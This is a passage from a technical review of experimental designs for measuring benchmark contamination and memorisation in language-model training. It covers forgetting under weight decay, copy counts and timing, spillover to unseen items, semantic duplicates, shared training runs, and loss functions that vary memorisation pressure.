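w = (1 − ηₛ₊₁λ)(1 − ηₛ₊₂λ) … (1 − ηₜλ)

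The fraction of an early update that remains after weight decay depends heavily on the length of the run. Hubble's published settings used a weight decay of 0.1 and a learning rate that averaged about 0.00022. With these settings, the earliest updates shrink to about 35% of their original size over the 48,000 steps of the shorter run, and to about 0.5% over the 238,500 steps of the longer one.

The fraction covers only the direct contribution, because an early update also changes later gradients. Bordt and colleagues therefore continued training the contaminated 124-million-parameter model with four values of weight decay, keeping everything else constant. Higher values made the model forget faster, and in every case it forgot faster than the formula alone would predict. Weight decay is not necessary for forgetting, because the gap still shrank with weight decay set to zero. It shrank more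 slowly, though, and a statistically significant difference remained at the point where the standard setting had removed it.

From such calculations, Bordt and colleagues infer that OLMo-7B has probably forgotten the first 40% of its training data, and Llama 3 405B the first 10%. They did not measure forgetting in those full runs, and for Llama they had to assume a value for weight decay. Two runs with identical exposure can therefore retain different amounts of their training data if their learning rates or weight decay differ, so a matched comparison should report both settings alongside exposure.

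### Hubble's tests of dilution and timing

Wei and colleagues tested dilution in larger models and with texts other than benchmark questions, including book passages and biographies. They randomly assigned each text to 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 copies, with fewer levels for small data sets. Fewer texts received the high counts, which kept the estimates precise at low counts and limited the amount of repeated text. For every text with 256 copies, about 28 had none and about 10 had one.

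To insert a copy, the researchers picked a training sequence, which normally consists of several documents joined end to end. They placed the text between two of these documents, with the usual end-of-document markers around it, and cut the sequence back to its original length of 2,048 tokens without cutting the inserted text. No sequence received more than one insertion. The model was therefore trained on each copy as an ordinary document, in a batch of the usual size, and the other documents stayed close to their original places. Unlike ordinary documents, however, an inserted text could never run across two sequences.

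The core experiment trained models with 1 or 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens, with or without the inserted texts, in every combination. The models trained without these texts matter for dilution because they show how much a model's answers to questions it has never seen also improve with longer training.

With the same number of copies, the 8-billion-parameter model memorised less on nearly all tasks after 500 billion tokens than after 100 billion. After 100 billion tokens, one copy was enough to raise accuracy on three of the benchmarks. The larger models needed fewer copies than the smaller ones, as Bordt and colleagues also found.

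To study timing, Wei and colleagues trained six more models with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, restricting the insertions to one half or one quarter of training. When all the copies fell in the first quarter, the final model had not memorised them. When they fell in the last quarter, it had memorised more than the model whose copies were spread over the whole run. For texts with 256 copies, measured every 2,000 steps, memorisation rose during the insertions, peaked when they ended and then declined. By the formula above, more than a third of the direct contribution of the first-quarter updates should have survived to the end of training, so weight decay alone can't explain the loss.

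Moving all the copies into one quarter also packs them four times as densely, so these runs changed position and spacing together. Results on spacing are less consistent. Bordt and colleagues grouped questions by the average position of their randomly placed copies. The gap was smallest for questions seen early on average, larger for those seen mostly late, and largest for those spread evenly through training. In Hubble, late copies had a larger effect than evenly spread ones. The experiments differ in how strongly they concentrated the copies, which may explain the disagreement. Average position is also only a rough guide to spacing, because copies bunched around the midpoint have the same average as evenly spread ones. It should be compared only among questions repeated the same number of times, since the average of 144 random positions is nearly always close to the middle, while the average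 of four often is not.

Until the effect of spacing is clearer, the safest design is to insert the benchmark items at the same points in every run. A researcher can choose these points once and reuse them across the sweep, changing only the setting under study.

### Wording and the text that makes way

Copies of an item can differ in content. Shihab and colleagues tested exact text, paraphrases, text with its words shuffled, and answers alone. The contrast with the clean run was 1.01 for exact text, 0.70 for paraphrases, 0.44 for shuffled text, and near zero for answers alone. This order was the same in all five seeds, but exposure was not matched across the four conditions, because only 138 of the 200 items had an acceptable paraphrase and the forms differed in length. The researchers therefore don't treat the ranking as a causal comparison, which would require retraining every condition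 on those 138 items with equal numbers of copies and tokens.

Whether paraphrases help can also depend on what the model has to recall. Wei and colleagues trained versions of Hubble on paraphrases of the MMLU questions and the biographies, wording each copy differently. These models scored at chance on the original MMLU questions but did learn facts from the biographies. When given the rest of a biography and asked to choose a missing detail, the 8-billion-parameter model was right 89% of the time, compared with 100% after training on exact copies. When given only the person's name, it did better than the model trained on exact copies. Researchers matching exposure should keep the exact strings, including the answer and any formatting, the same across runs.

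If a researcher inserts text into the training data and trains on everything, the contaminated model takes more steps than the clean one. If the number of steps is fixed, some of the other text drops out. Replacing a chosen passage of equal length makes it clear which text was lost. The choice of method may hardly matter in pretraining, as Hubble's insertions made up less than 0.1% of the tokens, but fine-tuning sets are much smaller. Spiesberger and colleagues kept their set at 10,000 examples and changed 500 of them to contaminate it. Adding 500 examples instead would have given the contaminated model 5% more training, which could have caused part of any improvement.

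With replacement, the model also loses whatever it would have learned from the removed text. The crossed design reduces this problem by replacing seen items with other items of the same kind. In Singh's pairs, each adapter trained on two versions of the association for each of its 512 tasks, with each version repeated 32 times. Both adapters therefore had 32,768 such examples, along with the same background material.

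### An early result that pointed the other way

In *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran one of the first experiments to vary how many copies of the evaluation data a model was trained on. They trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens, inserting each evaluation set up to 20 times. Scores on sentiment classification, MMLU and SQuAD rose at first, then began to fall at around 10 copies. At 20 copies, some were lower than the scores of the model trained with none. On a news-summarisation task, measures of word overlap kept rising, while a broader quality score rose and then fell.

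Later experiments have not found a general downturn of this kind. Bordt and colleagues found that accuracy kept rising up to 144 copies at every model size, and Hubble's seen and unseen MMLU questions kept getting easier to tell apart up to 256 copies. Schaeffer and colleagues saw large gains on MATH at around 100 copies.

Several features of the earlier experiment may explain the difference. Its models scored close to chance on two of the benchmarks (22.9% on four-choice MMLU questions and 48.3% on two-way sentiment classification), so small changes could produce a rise and a fall. Adding one copy of MMLU with its answers to the training data raised the score by only 0.3 points. Jiang and colleagues also inserted the complete evaluation sets, which left no unseen items. Scores could have fallen because a model became worse at language in general, even if it remembered the test better. Unseen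 items from the same benchmark would have helped to separate memory of the test from general language ability. Finally, each additional copy increased the share of repeated text. Wei and colleagues, who kept that share very low, cite earlier work in which general performance could suffer once repeated text exceeded 3% of the data.

The same experiment shows the choice between matching repetitions and matching share. Jiang and colleagues raised the number of copies of the test data from 10 to 60 for a larger model, because its corpus of 19.8 billion tokens was six times as large. This kept the ratio of test data to other data constant but gave the larger model six times as many copies. They also trained it for a fixed number of steps instead of one complete pass, so it may not have seen the test data exactly 60 times.

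### Exposure from before the experiment

Most researchers cannot afford to pretrain a model and start from a released checkpoint instead. They rarely know how often it has already met the benchmark. If S(n) is the average score after n exposures, j is the unknown number of earlier exposures and k is the number added in the experiment, then a comparison with a clean run from the same checkpoint measures

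S(j + k) − S(j)

rather than S(k) − S(0). The earlier exposure is present in both runs, so the score it produced cancels. What remains is the effect of k additional exposures. Shihab and colleagues limit their own conclusion in this way, because they could not rule out that the data behind their Pythia checkpoint contained SQuAD.

Even when a model is trained from scratch, its web text can already contain benchmark questions. Bordt and colleagues searched FineWeb-Edu for the longest string it shared with each of their questions. Four of the seven benchmarks had little overlap, but some questions from ARC-Easy, MMLU and BoolQ appeared almost word for word, usually fewer than ten times in 100 billion tokens. Because they randomly assigned questions to the held-out and inserted groups, these questions were spread across both, and comparing the groups still measures the effect of the additional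 copies.

The size of that effect may depend heavily on j. If the model already answers an item correctly, more copies cannot raise its accuracy on that item. Jiang and colleagues probably met this problem with AG News, a news-classification benchmark. Even without deliberately inserted copies, their model outperformed OpenAI's released GPT-2 models, and adding copies did not significantly improve it. They suggest that the benchmark was already in their training text. On its own, the flat result could have been mistaken for evidence that the model did not memorise AG News.

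Earlier exposure can reverse a comparison between settings. In the accuracies reported by Bordt and colleagues, going from no copies to 12 raises the score by 15 points for the smallest model and 30 for the largest, so the larger model appears to memorise more. Going from 12 copies to 32 raises it by 24 points for the smallest and 10 for the largest. A researcher whose checkpoints had already been trained on the equivalent of 12 copies would see the second pattern and could conclude that smaller models memorise more. Difference in differences does not correct this, because the earlier exposure has changed how much each model can still gain.

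The same difficulty can arise when a sweep changes the learning rate or the memorisation pressure. One setting might preserve the checkpoint's existing memorisation of an item while another weakens it, so the new copies add to different starting levels. Comparing released checkpoints adds another problem because j may differ between them. If the seen and unseen sets were not assigned at random, j may also differ between the sets, and the gap then includes the effect of old exposure as well as new.

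Scoring the checkpoint before the experiment shows how much the model's score on each item can still improve. If researchers exclude items that the checkpoint already answers reliably, they should do so before the random split so that the exclusion affects both sets alike. A low starting score does not prove that the model never saw an item, because the model may have seen the item and forgotten it.

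Searching the training data is more direct when the data are public. Wei and colleagues removed 7,540 documents that matched their longer inserted texts. Doing the same for short test questions would have discarded too many documents, so they instead dropped the questions that already appeared word for word. Such searches miss reworded copies, which may be common. For MBPP, a set of short programming problems, Spiesberger and colleagues estimate that about 4 in every 10,000 training examples are equivalent in meaning to any given test item. At that rate, a million examples would contain about 400 unrecorded exposures per item.

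New items protect best against earlier exposure. Wei and colleagues included two test sets published after their training text was collected, which makes earlier exposure unlikely. Singh used invented associations that no earlier text could contain, so the models' earlier exposure was zero and the experiment measured the effect of their total exposure. However, invented associations differ from ordinary benchmark questions, which a model can often answer partly from general knowledge.

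## Does training on the seen items change scores on the unseen ones?

It often does. A model that trains on half of a benchmark can learn the answer format, a way of solving the problems, or facts that also help with the other half. This spillover raises the unseen score, so the seen-unseen gap understates how much the training inflated the benchmark score. Training on the seen items can also lower the unseen score, which makes the gap larger than the rise on the seen items. Only a comparison with a clean model can show which has happened.

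### What a clean model adds to the gap

Let S and U be the contaminated model's average scores on the seen and unseen items, and let S₀ and U₀ be the clean model's scores on the same two sets. Spillover is U − U₀. The total rise on the seen items, S − S₀, contains the memorisation effect and also whatever the model learned about each item from the other seen items. If the split was random, the unseen items should gain about as much from other items as the seen ones do. Subtracting spillover from the total rise therefore gives an estimate of the memorisation effect:

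(S − S₀) − (U − U₀)

This is the difference in differences, with the clean model as the first setting. In the invented example below, a model has trained on half of a logic benchmark.

| Accuracy (%) | Clean model | Contaminated model | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen items | 51 | 70 | +19 |
| Unseen items | 50 | 65 | +15 |
| Seen-unseen gap | 1 | 5 | +4 |

A researcher with only the contaminated model would find a gap of 5 points between the seen and unseen items and might conclude that contamination had added about that much to the seen score. Comparison with the clean model shows that contamination added 19 points on the seen items and 15 on the unseen ones. The memorisation effect is only 4 points, but the score on the whole benchmark has risen by 17. Discarding the seen items, a common correction for contamination, would leave a score of 65%, which is still 15 points too high.

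A researcher studying memorisation needs the figure of 4 points, while someone deciding how far to trust the benchmark score needs the 17.

### How one item can affect another

Some spillover comes from format alone. Wei and colleagues generated Hubble's fictional biographies from a template and inserted some of them into the training data. Models trained on these biographies assigned higher probability than the clean models did to other biographies that neither had been trained on. A shared template can therefore lower the loss on unseen texts even when the training data contains nothing about the people in them.

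Items can also share content. ELLie, one of Hubble's test sets, tests whether models can work out what is missing from an incomplete sentence. The clean models scored close to zero on it, but the contaminated models scored above 50% even on items that Wei and colleagues had not inserted. Many ELLie items have the same first sentence and differ only in the question that follows. These related items had passed the researchers' check for duplicates, and random assignment had put them into groups with different numbers of copies. Wei and colleagues concluded that they could not use ELLie to study how the number of copies affects memorisation.

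Shared content can also lower scores. WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, consists of pairs of nearly identical sentences in which a small change reverses the right answer. Wei and colleagues inserted at most one sentence from each pair into the training data. The contaminated models did worse on the partners of inserted sentences than on unrelated unseen sentences, presumably because they repeated the memorized answer where it was wrong. If the unseen set contained many such partners, the gap between seen and unseen scores would overstate how much the training had helped on the seen items.

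### Soft contamination

Spiesberger and colleagues studied spillover from semantic duplicates, which are training examples that pose the same underlying problem as a test item in different words or with a different story. They call the presence of these duplicates in training data soft contamination. MuSR suits this experiment because a program builds each item from a tree of facts, which a language model then turns into a long story. In the murder mysteries, for example, the reader must decide which of two suspects is guilty. Changing some of the facts and generating a new story produces a semantic duplicate.

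The researchers split MuSR into 125 seen and 125 unseen items and fine-tuned three base models on sets of 10,000 examples. The clean set contained no MuSR items. For the exact-duplicate set, they replaced 500 of the clean examples with four copies of each seen item, and for the semantic-duplicate set, they replaced 500 with four new versions of each seen item. Training made ten passes through the data, so a model given the exact duplicates was trained on every seen item 40 times. The researchers then sampled 20 answers to each question.

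| Model | Fine-tuning set | Seen (%) | Unseen (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | Clean | 52.5 | 51.0 | 1.5 |
| | Semantic duplicates | 69.4 | 62.4 | 7.0 |
| | Exact duplicates | 75.5 | 51.2 | 24.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | Clean | 60.4 | 59.0 | 1.4 |
| | Semantic duplicates | 73.6 | 68.9 | 4.7 |
| | Exact duplicates | 99.2 | 65.6 | 33.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Clean | 62.3 | 63.3 | −1.0 |
| | Semantic duplicates | 77.6 | 74.7 | 2.9 |
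| | Exact duplicates | 100.0 | 75.0 | 25.0 |

Compared with clean fine-tuning, semantic duplicates raised Olmo's accuracy by 16.9 points on the seen items and 11.4 on the unseen ones. Accuracy rose by 13.2 and 9.9 points for Qwen3-8B, and by 15.3 and 11.4 for Qwen3.5-9B. In all three models, the rise on the unseen items was at least two-thirds of the rise on the seen ones, and the remaining gap was 7 points or less. Exact duplicates produced much larger gaps. With them, unseen scores were also 6.6 and 11.7 points higher in the two Qwen models, but almost unchanged in Olmo.

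The Olmo result is the least certain. After five passes, the model trained on semantic duplicates scored 56.5% on the unseen items and the clean model scored 57.4%. Over the next five passes the clean model fell to 51.0%, which accounts for more than half of the final difference of 11.4 points. If that fall was due to chance in one run, the true spillover may be nearer 5 points. The reported p-value of 0.037 doesn't rule this out, because the test reflects variation between items rather than between training runs. By contrast, after five passes both Qwen models trained on semantic duplicates already scored significantly higher on the unseen items than their clean counterparts.

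These results also show why the clean model has to go through the same fine-tuning. Clean fine-tuning alone raised Qwen3-8B from 51.2% to 59.0% on the unseen items, although the data contained no MuSR. Using the original checkpoint as the clean model would have put the estimated spillover from semantic duplicates at 17.7 points instead of 9.9.

### When exact copies spread and when they don't

The amount of spillover on the same benchmark can vary widely between training setups. In the experiment described earlier, Spiesberger and colleagues trained adapters for an instruction-tuned version of Olmo 3 on the duplicates alone, and accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves of MuSR. With exact duplicates, the model reached 87.9% on seen items and 87.3% on unseen ones. But when exact duplicates made up 5% of a general fine-tuning set for the base model, accuracy on unseen items was barely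 higher than in the clean run.

One likely reason is that the adapter experiment taught the model how to solve the mysteries. Its training answers included step-by-step reasoning by a stronger model. Accuracy after training on exact duplicates was 82.5% with reasoning from GPT-4.1 mini and 87.1% with reasoning from Claude Opus 4.5. The questions were the same, so the quality of the reasoning evidently mattered.

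Spiesberger and colleagues ran similar adapter experiments on two other benchmarks, comparing the results with the model before fine-tuning. On MBPP, a set of short programming problems, training on exact duplicates raised accuracy from 46.4% to 63.0% on the seen items but only to 48.8% on the unseen ones. Training on semantic duplicates raised it to 55.1% on the seen items and 53.6% on the unseen ones. The gap between seen and unseen items was therefore much smaller with semantic duplicates, although they improved accuracy on the unseen items more than exact duplicates did.

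Training lowered scores on ZebraLogic, a set of logic-grid puzzles. When the researchers trained on versions of the seen puzzles with new wording, shuffled clues and different subject matter, accuracy fell from 36.9% to 28.0% on the seen half and 28.4% on the unseen half. The gap between the halves was close to zero, as it was after the large improvement on MuSR. The researchers tentatively suggest that the combined changes made the training examples too different from the real puzzles. The ZebraLogic results call for some caution because Olmo 3's earlier training data contained at least 49.5% of the test set, so many of the unseen puzzles were new only to the fine-tuning experiment.

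### Why Hubble found so little

In Hubble, Wei and colleagues inserted some benchmark items into the training data, but this did not raise scores on most of the items they left out. The contaminated models did slightly better than the clean ones on unseen PopQA questions, which ask for facts, and in some settings on HellaSwag, which asks for the best continuation of a passage. They did worse on unseen WinoGrande items and in a few other HellaSwag settings. Schaeffer and colleagues' result on MATH is consistent with this, since their models' gains disappeared when the numbers in a problem changed.

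Wei and colleagues suggest that a few test examples in pretraining are not enough for a model to learn the task. All of Hubble's insertions, including the books and biographies, made up 0.08% of the tokens in the shorter runs. In the MuSR experiment, 5% of the training examples came from one narrow task, and the researchers tested the models immediately afterwards. A model trained on about three MuSR stories in every batch of 64 examples has far more opportunity to learn the task than one trained on a benchmark question among millions of web pages.

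The benchmarks also differ in how much their items have in common. One program produced all the MuSR mysteries, so a method that works on one is likely to work on others. MMLU's questions cover many subjects and PopQA's cover separate facts, so knowing one answer helps little with another.

The scoring method may also have contributed. For most of its benchmarks, Hubble compares the probabilities of fixed answer choices, which leaves the model little to learn about how to present an answer. Among the standard test sets, only PopQA requires the model to write an answer, which must match the expected one exactly. Learning to reply with a short name could explain the small gain on unseen PopQA questions. The large gain on unseen ELLie items also came from written answers, though the shared sentences could account for much of it.

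Neither study varied these features one at a time, so it isn't clear which matters most. Hubble's result is somewhat reassuring about test questions scattered through pretraining data, but it doesn't justify skipping the clean model in a fine-tuning experiment.

### Training on the test task

Models can learn a benchmark's task without training on any of its items. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) use "training on the test task" for the growing set of practices that use knowledge about evaluation tasks during training. An example would be adding many multiple-choice questions to the training data because important benchmarks use that format. They distinguish these practices from contamination and don't regard them as misconduct.

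Training on task-relevant data can still distort comparisons between models, since one family may appear better than another only because its developers gave it more of that training. To adjust for this, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned every model on the same task-relevant data before testing it. Before the adjustment, newer models seemed to get higher MMLU scores than older ones with the same amount of pretraining compute. Afterwards, old and new models followed the same trend. Accuracy also began to rise at much smaller model sizes, so the seemingly sudden new ability of large models was partly due to small models' lack of training on the task.

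Training on the seen items can give a model practice with the benchmark's question format. How much this helps depends on how much practice the model has already had. A base model that has rarely answered multiple-choice questions may improve on the whole benchmark after a few hundred examples, while a model with extensive practice may improve only on the seen items. The same exposure can therefore raise two models' scores on the unseen items by different amounts. The gap between seen and unseen scores can also differ if the practice changes how many of the seen items a model could answer without remembering them.

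A second kind of clean model can separate the effect of practicing the task from the effect of seeing the benchmark. Instead of the seen items, it trains on an equal number of new examples of the same task in the same format. If its unseen score rises as much as the contaminated model's, practice explains the spillover. For MuSR, such examples would be easy to make because the original program can generate new stories.

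### Several doses in one run, or one run per dose

A researcher can measure how memorisation grows with repetition by putting groups of items into the same training run at different doses, meaning different numbers of copies. Hubble and the experiments of Bordt and colleagues used this design. One run gives results for every dose, and all groups share initial weights, surrounding text and optimiser settings. Training a separate model for each dose prevents the groups from influencing one another, but each added dose requires another training run.

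In their MATH experiment, Schaeffer and colleagues trained a separate model for each combination of five model sizes and nine doses. They noted that the expense limited how large their models could be, and described the shared-run design as "cheaper but messier". Because they did not repeat runs, a difference between neighbouring doses may come from chance in training, although a trend across many doses and sizes is harder to attribute to chance.

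In a shared run, training on heavily exposed items can also raise scores on lightly exposed ones. Suppose a clean model scores 47% on every group, while the model from the shared run scores 50% on held-out items and 54% on items with four copies. If spillover is the same for both groups, memorisation accounts for 4 points of the 7-point gain on the four-copy items, and spillover accounts for the other 3. Perhaps most of that spillover comes from items the model saw 144 times, so a model that saw each item only four times might score below 54%.

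To test whether different kinds of inserted text affect each other, Wei and colleagues trained three additional models with 1 billion parameters: one with only the copyright texts, one with only the private information and one with only the test sets. Each matched the model trained on all three when tested on its own kind of text. This supports combining unrelated experiments in one run. It doesn't show whether one benchmark affects another, or whether the 256-copy group affects the single-copy group, because the test-set model was trained on all of those items together. ELLie shows that items within the same test set can influence each other.

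### Testing for dependence before a shared run

In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) extended the shared run to ten unrelated experiments. They retrained OLMo-2-1B (1.5 billion parameters) on 210 billion tokens. The experiments covered subjects such as benchmark contamination, mathematical reasoning and data poisoning, and together they changed 1.8% of the training data.

Their definition of independence compares what happens when an experiment runs alone and when it shares the run. Let Rᵢ(A) be the result of experiment i when the run contains the set of experiments A. The experiments are independent if, for every experiment i and every set T of the others,

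Rᵢ({i}) has the same distribution as Rᵢ({i} ∪ T)

The definition refers to distributions because two runs of the same experiment can differ by chance. It covers only runs that include experiment i, but a seen-unseen comparison also requires scores on the held-out items to have the same distribution whether or not the run contains the other groups. Otherwise, the held-out score can't be used in place of a clean model's score.

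Bordt and Pawelczyk look for dependence between experiments before a full training run. They take an existing checkpoint, train it for another 100 steps with the data from one experiment, and measure how the results of all the experiments change. They then return to the checkpoint and repeat this with each of the other experiments. In the resulting table, each row is a set of training data and each column is a result, so entries off the diagonal show how training for one experiment affects another. A final row shows the changes after training on all the experiments' data at once. Comparing it with the diagonal shows whether the experiments interfere when they run together. They also record how much each result fluctuates during 2,000 steps of ordinary training, to judge which changes are larger than chance.

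The method was first tried on ten common benchmarks, with each question and its correct answer inserted into the training data four times. Training on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, raised accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge questions by 6.2 points. A researcher who used ARC-Challenge as the unseen set for ARC-Easy would therefore underestimate the total effect of training on ARC-Easy. Many other pairs of benchmarks also affected each other, and training on all ten raised scores by more on average than training on each benchmark alone.

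The test found no significant dependence for the ten experiments in the main run, except that it left out the one on verbatim memorisation. That experiment concerns texts that are absent throughout training, and the existing checkpoint had already trained on them. A test of 100 steps could also miss influences that build up slowly.

Researchers also need to choose the share of changed tokens carefully. In trials, changing 0.001% of tokens generally had no measurable effect, changing 0.1% had clear effects, and changing 5% began to raise the loss on ordinary text. Most of the tests used about 1%.

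The test treated benchmark contamination as a single experiment, so it doesn't show whether the dose groups within that experiment affected each other. Bordt and Pawelczyk advise caution when two experiments target similar behaviour, as groups drawn from the same benchmarks do. A researcher could apply the same test to the groups by training a model briefly on the highest-dose group and scoring it on all the others.

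### How closely the modified model matched its baseline

The main run's clean model was an unusually good baseline because it shared the modified model's initial weights, learning-rate schedule and training batches, apart from the inserted data. Its loss on held-out text was 2.6088, compared with 2.6100 for the modified model. On 10,000 held-out benchmark questions, the clean model scored 55.51% and the modified model 55.15%, a difference smaller than the sampling error for a test of that size. Training on about 17,000 questions from the same seven benchmarks, repeated 4 to 144 times, therefore produced no measurable net spillover to the unseen questions.

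This is consistent with the 6.2-point rise on ARC-Challenge, a single closely related benchmark tested immediately after a short burst of training. The full run spread its insertions over 210 billion tokens, and its held-out score combined seven benchmarks after filtering for near-duplicates. Gains on some questions and losses on others would also cancel in the total.

One result in the contamination experiment remained puzzling. Bordt and Pawelczyk inserted additional groups of questions early in training and tracked how the model forgot them. At the end, the effect was still statistically significant for the questions with 144 copies and for those with only four, but not for the groups in between. The researchers suspect that the groups differed systematically from one another. The result could also be due to chance, because about one in ten 90% confidence intervals, the kind they used,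 will exclude zero when there is no true difference.

If the baseline model also does better on the four-copy group than on the held-out questions, the difference existed before any exposure. Subtracting the baseline's score for each group would then remove it.

### Which clean model and which extra items

The clean model that a design needs depends on how the researcher has arranged the exposure.

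| Design | Clean model to train | What it makes visible |
|---|---|---|
| One contaminated run with a random split | Same training with ordinary text in place of the seen items, scored on both sets | Spillover, and any existing difference between the sets |
| One run with groups at several doses | The same, scored separately on every group | Spillover from heavily repeated groups, and groups of unequal difficulty |
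| A separate run for each dose | A run at dose zero, with one unseen set that stays out of every run | Whether spillover grows with the dose |
| A crossed pair of runs | A run trained on neither set | Spillover that raises both sets equally |
| A sweep of a training setting | A clean run at each value of the setting | Whether the setting changes the scores without exposure, or the spillover |

Separate training runs need an unseen set as much as a shared run does. Schaeffer and colleagues inserted the complete MATH test set, so no original test problem remained unseen. Their reworded and altered problems partly served as an unseen set, but keeping a random half of the test set out of every run would have let them measure spillover to unseen problems of the original kind.

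A third set of items, from outside the benchmark, can show how far the effect of training extends. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend using a control benchmark from the same field on which the model already scores well above chance. TrueDetective, the set of detective puzzles they used as a control for MuSR, did not meet this standard. Olmo 3 scored 28% on it, and guessing would have scored about 24%, so the lack of improvement may mean only that the puzzles were too hard. The control for MBPP, another programming benchmark called HumanEval, was more informative. Training on semantic duplicates of MBPP items raised accuracy on HumanEval from 55.3% to 67.0%, which suggests that the model had learned something useful beyond the benchmark it trained on.

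The control items should stay out of the training data of every run, and the clean model should answer them too. Without the clean model's score, a researcher couldn't tell whether an improvement on the control items came from training on the seen items or from the rest of the training.

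## How can memorisation pressure be varied while exposure stays fixed?

A researcher can train several models on the same benchmark items, equally often and in the same form, and change only how hard training pushes each model to fit them. If the gap between scores on seen and unseen items then grows, unequal exposure cannot be the reason. Memory Dial, which Zhang and Emami released in April 2026, changes the pressure through the loss function. In their experiments, stronger pressure raised scores on seen items and barely changed scores on unseen items. But they do not compare these models with models that were not trained on the benchmark items, and they do not make clear how often each item appeared in training.

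### Ways to change the pressure

The learning rate is the simplest setting to change, since it scales every update. In *TRAP*, memorisation of private details increased with the learning rate in 14 of 15 series of runs. On a collection of essays, a model with 70 million parameters memorised least at the lowest rate, even though it made nine or ten passes through the data at that rate and only three to five at higher rates, so longer training could not explain the increase there. A higher rate also makes a model more confident about everything it trains on, so one of the scores in *TRAP* compares each model with a reference model trained at the same rate.

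Batch size also affects memorisation. In *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025), Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues pretrained models on web text mixed with book passages that appeared between 1 and 128 times. For the same amount of computation, smaller batches with more frequent updates modestly reduced memorisation.

A researcher can also change the loss itself. Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!*, lowered the pressure by leaving some tokens out of the loss:

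L = −(1/|G|) Σᵢ Gᵢ log P(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

Here Gᵢ is 0 for an omitted token and 1 for any other, and |G| is the number of tokens that remain. The model still reads the omitted tokens as context for later ones, but it isn't trained to produce them. Whether a token is omitted depends on the tokens before it, so a passage has the same omissions every time it appears. If the omissions varied randomly between appearances, the model would eventually learn the whole passage.

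To test this "goldfish loss", Hans and colleagues trained models with 1.1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens, including 2,000 Wikipedia passages repeated 50 times each. They also trained a control model without these passages. The model with the standard loss reproduced some of the passages exactly. When the loss omitted a third or a quarter of the tokens, the model's continuations were mostly no closer to the originals than the control model's were.

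The experiment covers three of the four combinations of loss and exposure. It leaves out a model trained with the goldfish loss but without the repeated passages, which would show how the loss affects continuations of unfamiliar text. Matching exposure is also complicated, because both models read the same text but the goldfish model learned to predict fewer tokens. Its validation loss was higher when both models had read the same number of tokens, but similar when the researchers matched the number of tokens that counted towards the training loss.

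Changing the input can also have a large effect. Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, fine-tuned models to rewrite emails and to end some of them with a four-digit code. When the models could copy the code from the input, they later failed to recall it without that help, even after extensive repetition. Recall could become reliable when the input didn't include the code. The number of repetitions therefore doesn't determine the pressure. Unlike Memory Dial, this method changes the text that the model reads, so exposure is no longer matched in form.

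### Memory Dial's loss function

Before a language model assigns probabilities, it computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. If z(v) is the logit for token v, the model's probability for that token is

p(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(w))

where the sum runs over all tokens w. The standard loss is −log p(y), where y is the token that actually came next. Memory Dial also uses a sharpened version, which divides every logit by a temperature τ:

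p_τ(v) = exp(z(v)/τ) / Σ exp(z(w)/τ)

When τ is below 1, the differences between logits grow, and more of the probability goes to the leading token. The sharpened loss is −log p_τ(y), and a coefficient α between 0 and 1 mixes the two losses:

L = (1 − α) × standard loss + α × sharpened loss

At α = 0, the model trains with the standard loss. In the main experiments τ is 0.1, which multiplies every logit by ten.

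Suppose only two tokens are possible and their logits differ by 1. The table gives the loss when the correct token has the higher logit and when it has the lower one.

| Correct token | α = 0 | α = 0.6 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher logit | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.00005 |
| Lower logit | 1.31 | 6.53 | 10.00 |

Raising α makes the penalty for mistakes much larger and nearly removes the penalty for tokens that the model already ranks first. The mixture applies to ordinary text as well as benchmark items, but only the inserted benchmark items recur during training, and Zhang and Emami expect the stronger signal to affect those items most. Raising α also changes the size of the gradients, so it may alter more than the pressure to memorise.

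### Six models and five benchmarks

Zhang and Emami used five multiple-choice benchmarks: ARC, BoolQ, PiQA, OpenBookQA (elementary science) and COPA (choosing the more likely cause or effect of an event). They took 50 seen and 950 unseen items from each. They trained six models at α values of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, with three seeds per setting. The models were DistilGPT2 (82 million parameters), GPT-2 Small (124 million), TinyLLaMA (1.1 billion) and three that the paper calls OPT-250M, OPT-13B and OPT-27B.

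Each training step combined eight passages of ordinary text with eight seen items, each with its question and correct answer. The ordinary text came from a corpus that excluded benchmark data. Every run lasted 449 steps. The learning rate rose to 0.00005 over the first 200 steps, and the optimiser settings were the same at every α.

Zhang and Emami say they trained the smaller models either from scratch or from existing weights. A run of 449 steps covers only 7,184 passages and items, far too few to teach a model English from scratch, so the accuracies they report must come from models with earlier training. The two largest models started from released checkpoints, whose earlier training may have included the benchmarks.

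Two of the OPT names don't match any released model. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) lists versions with 125M, 350M, 1.3B, 2.7B, 6.7B, 13B, 30B, 66B and 175B parameters. "OPT-27B" and "OPT-13B" may be the 2.7B and 1.3B versions with their decimal points missing. This is plausible because no run used more than two GPUs with 80 GB of memory each. Training with AdamW typically takes about 16 bytes per parameter, or roughly 430 GB for a 27B model and 43 GB for a 2.7B model. Memory-saving techniques could narrow the difference, so this isn't proof. If the decimal points are missing, the largest model is about 33 times the size of the smallest, rather than 330 times.

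### What changed as the pressure rose

Accuracy on seen items increased with α for all 30 combinations of model and benchmark. The slope, or change in accuracy per unit of α, averaged 0.097 across benchmarks for DistilGPT2 and 0.206 for OPT-27B, equivalent to about 10 and 21 percentage points over the full range of α. Zhang and Emami conclude that larger models respond more strongly to memorisation pressure. This agrees with Bordt and colleagues' finding that larger models need fewer copies to memorise, although the models in Zhang and Emami's sweep also differ in their earlier training.

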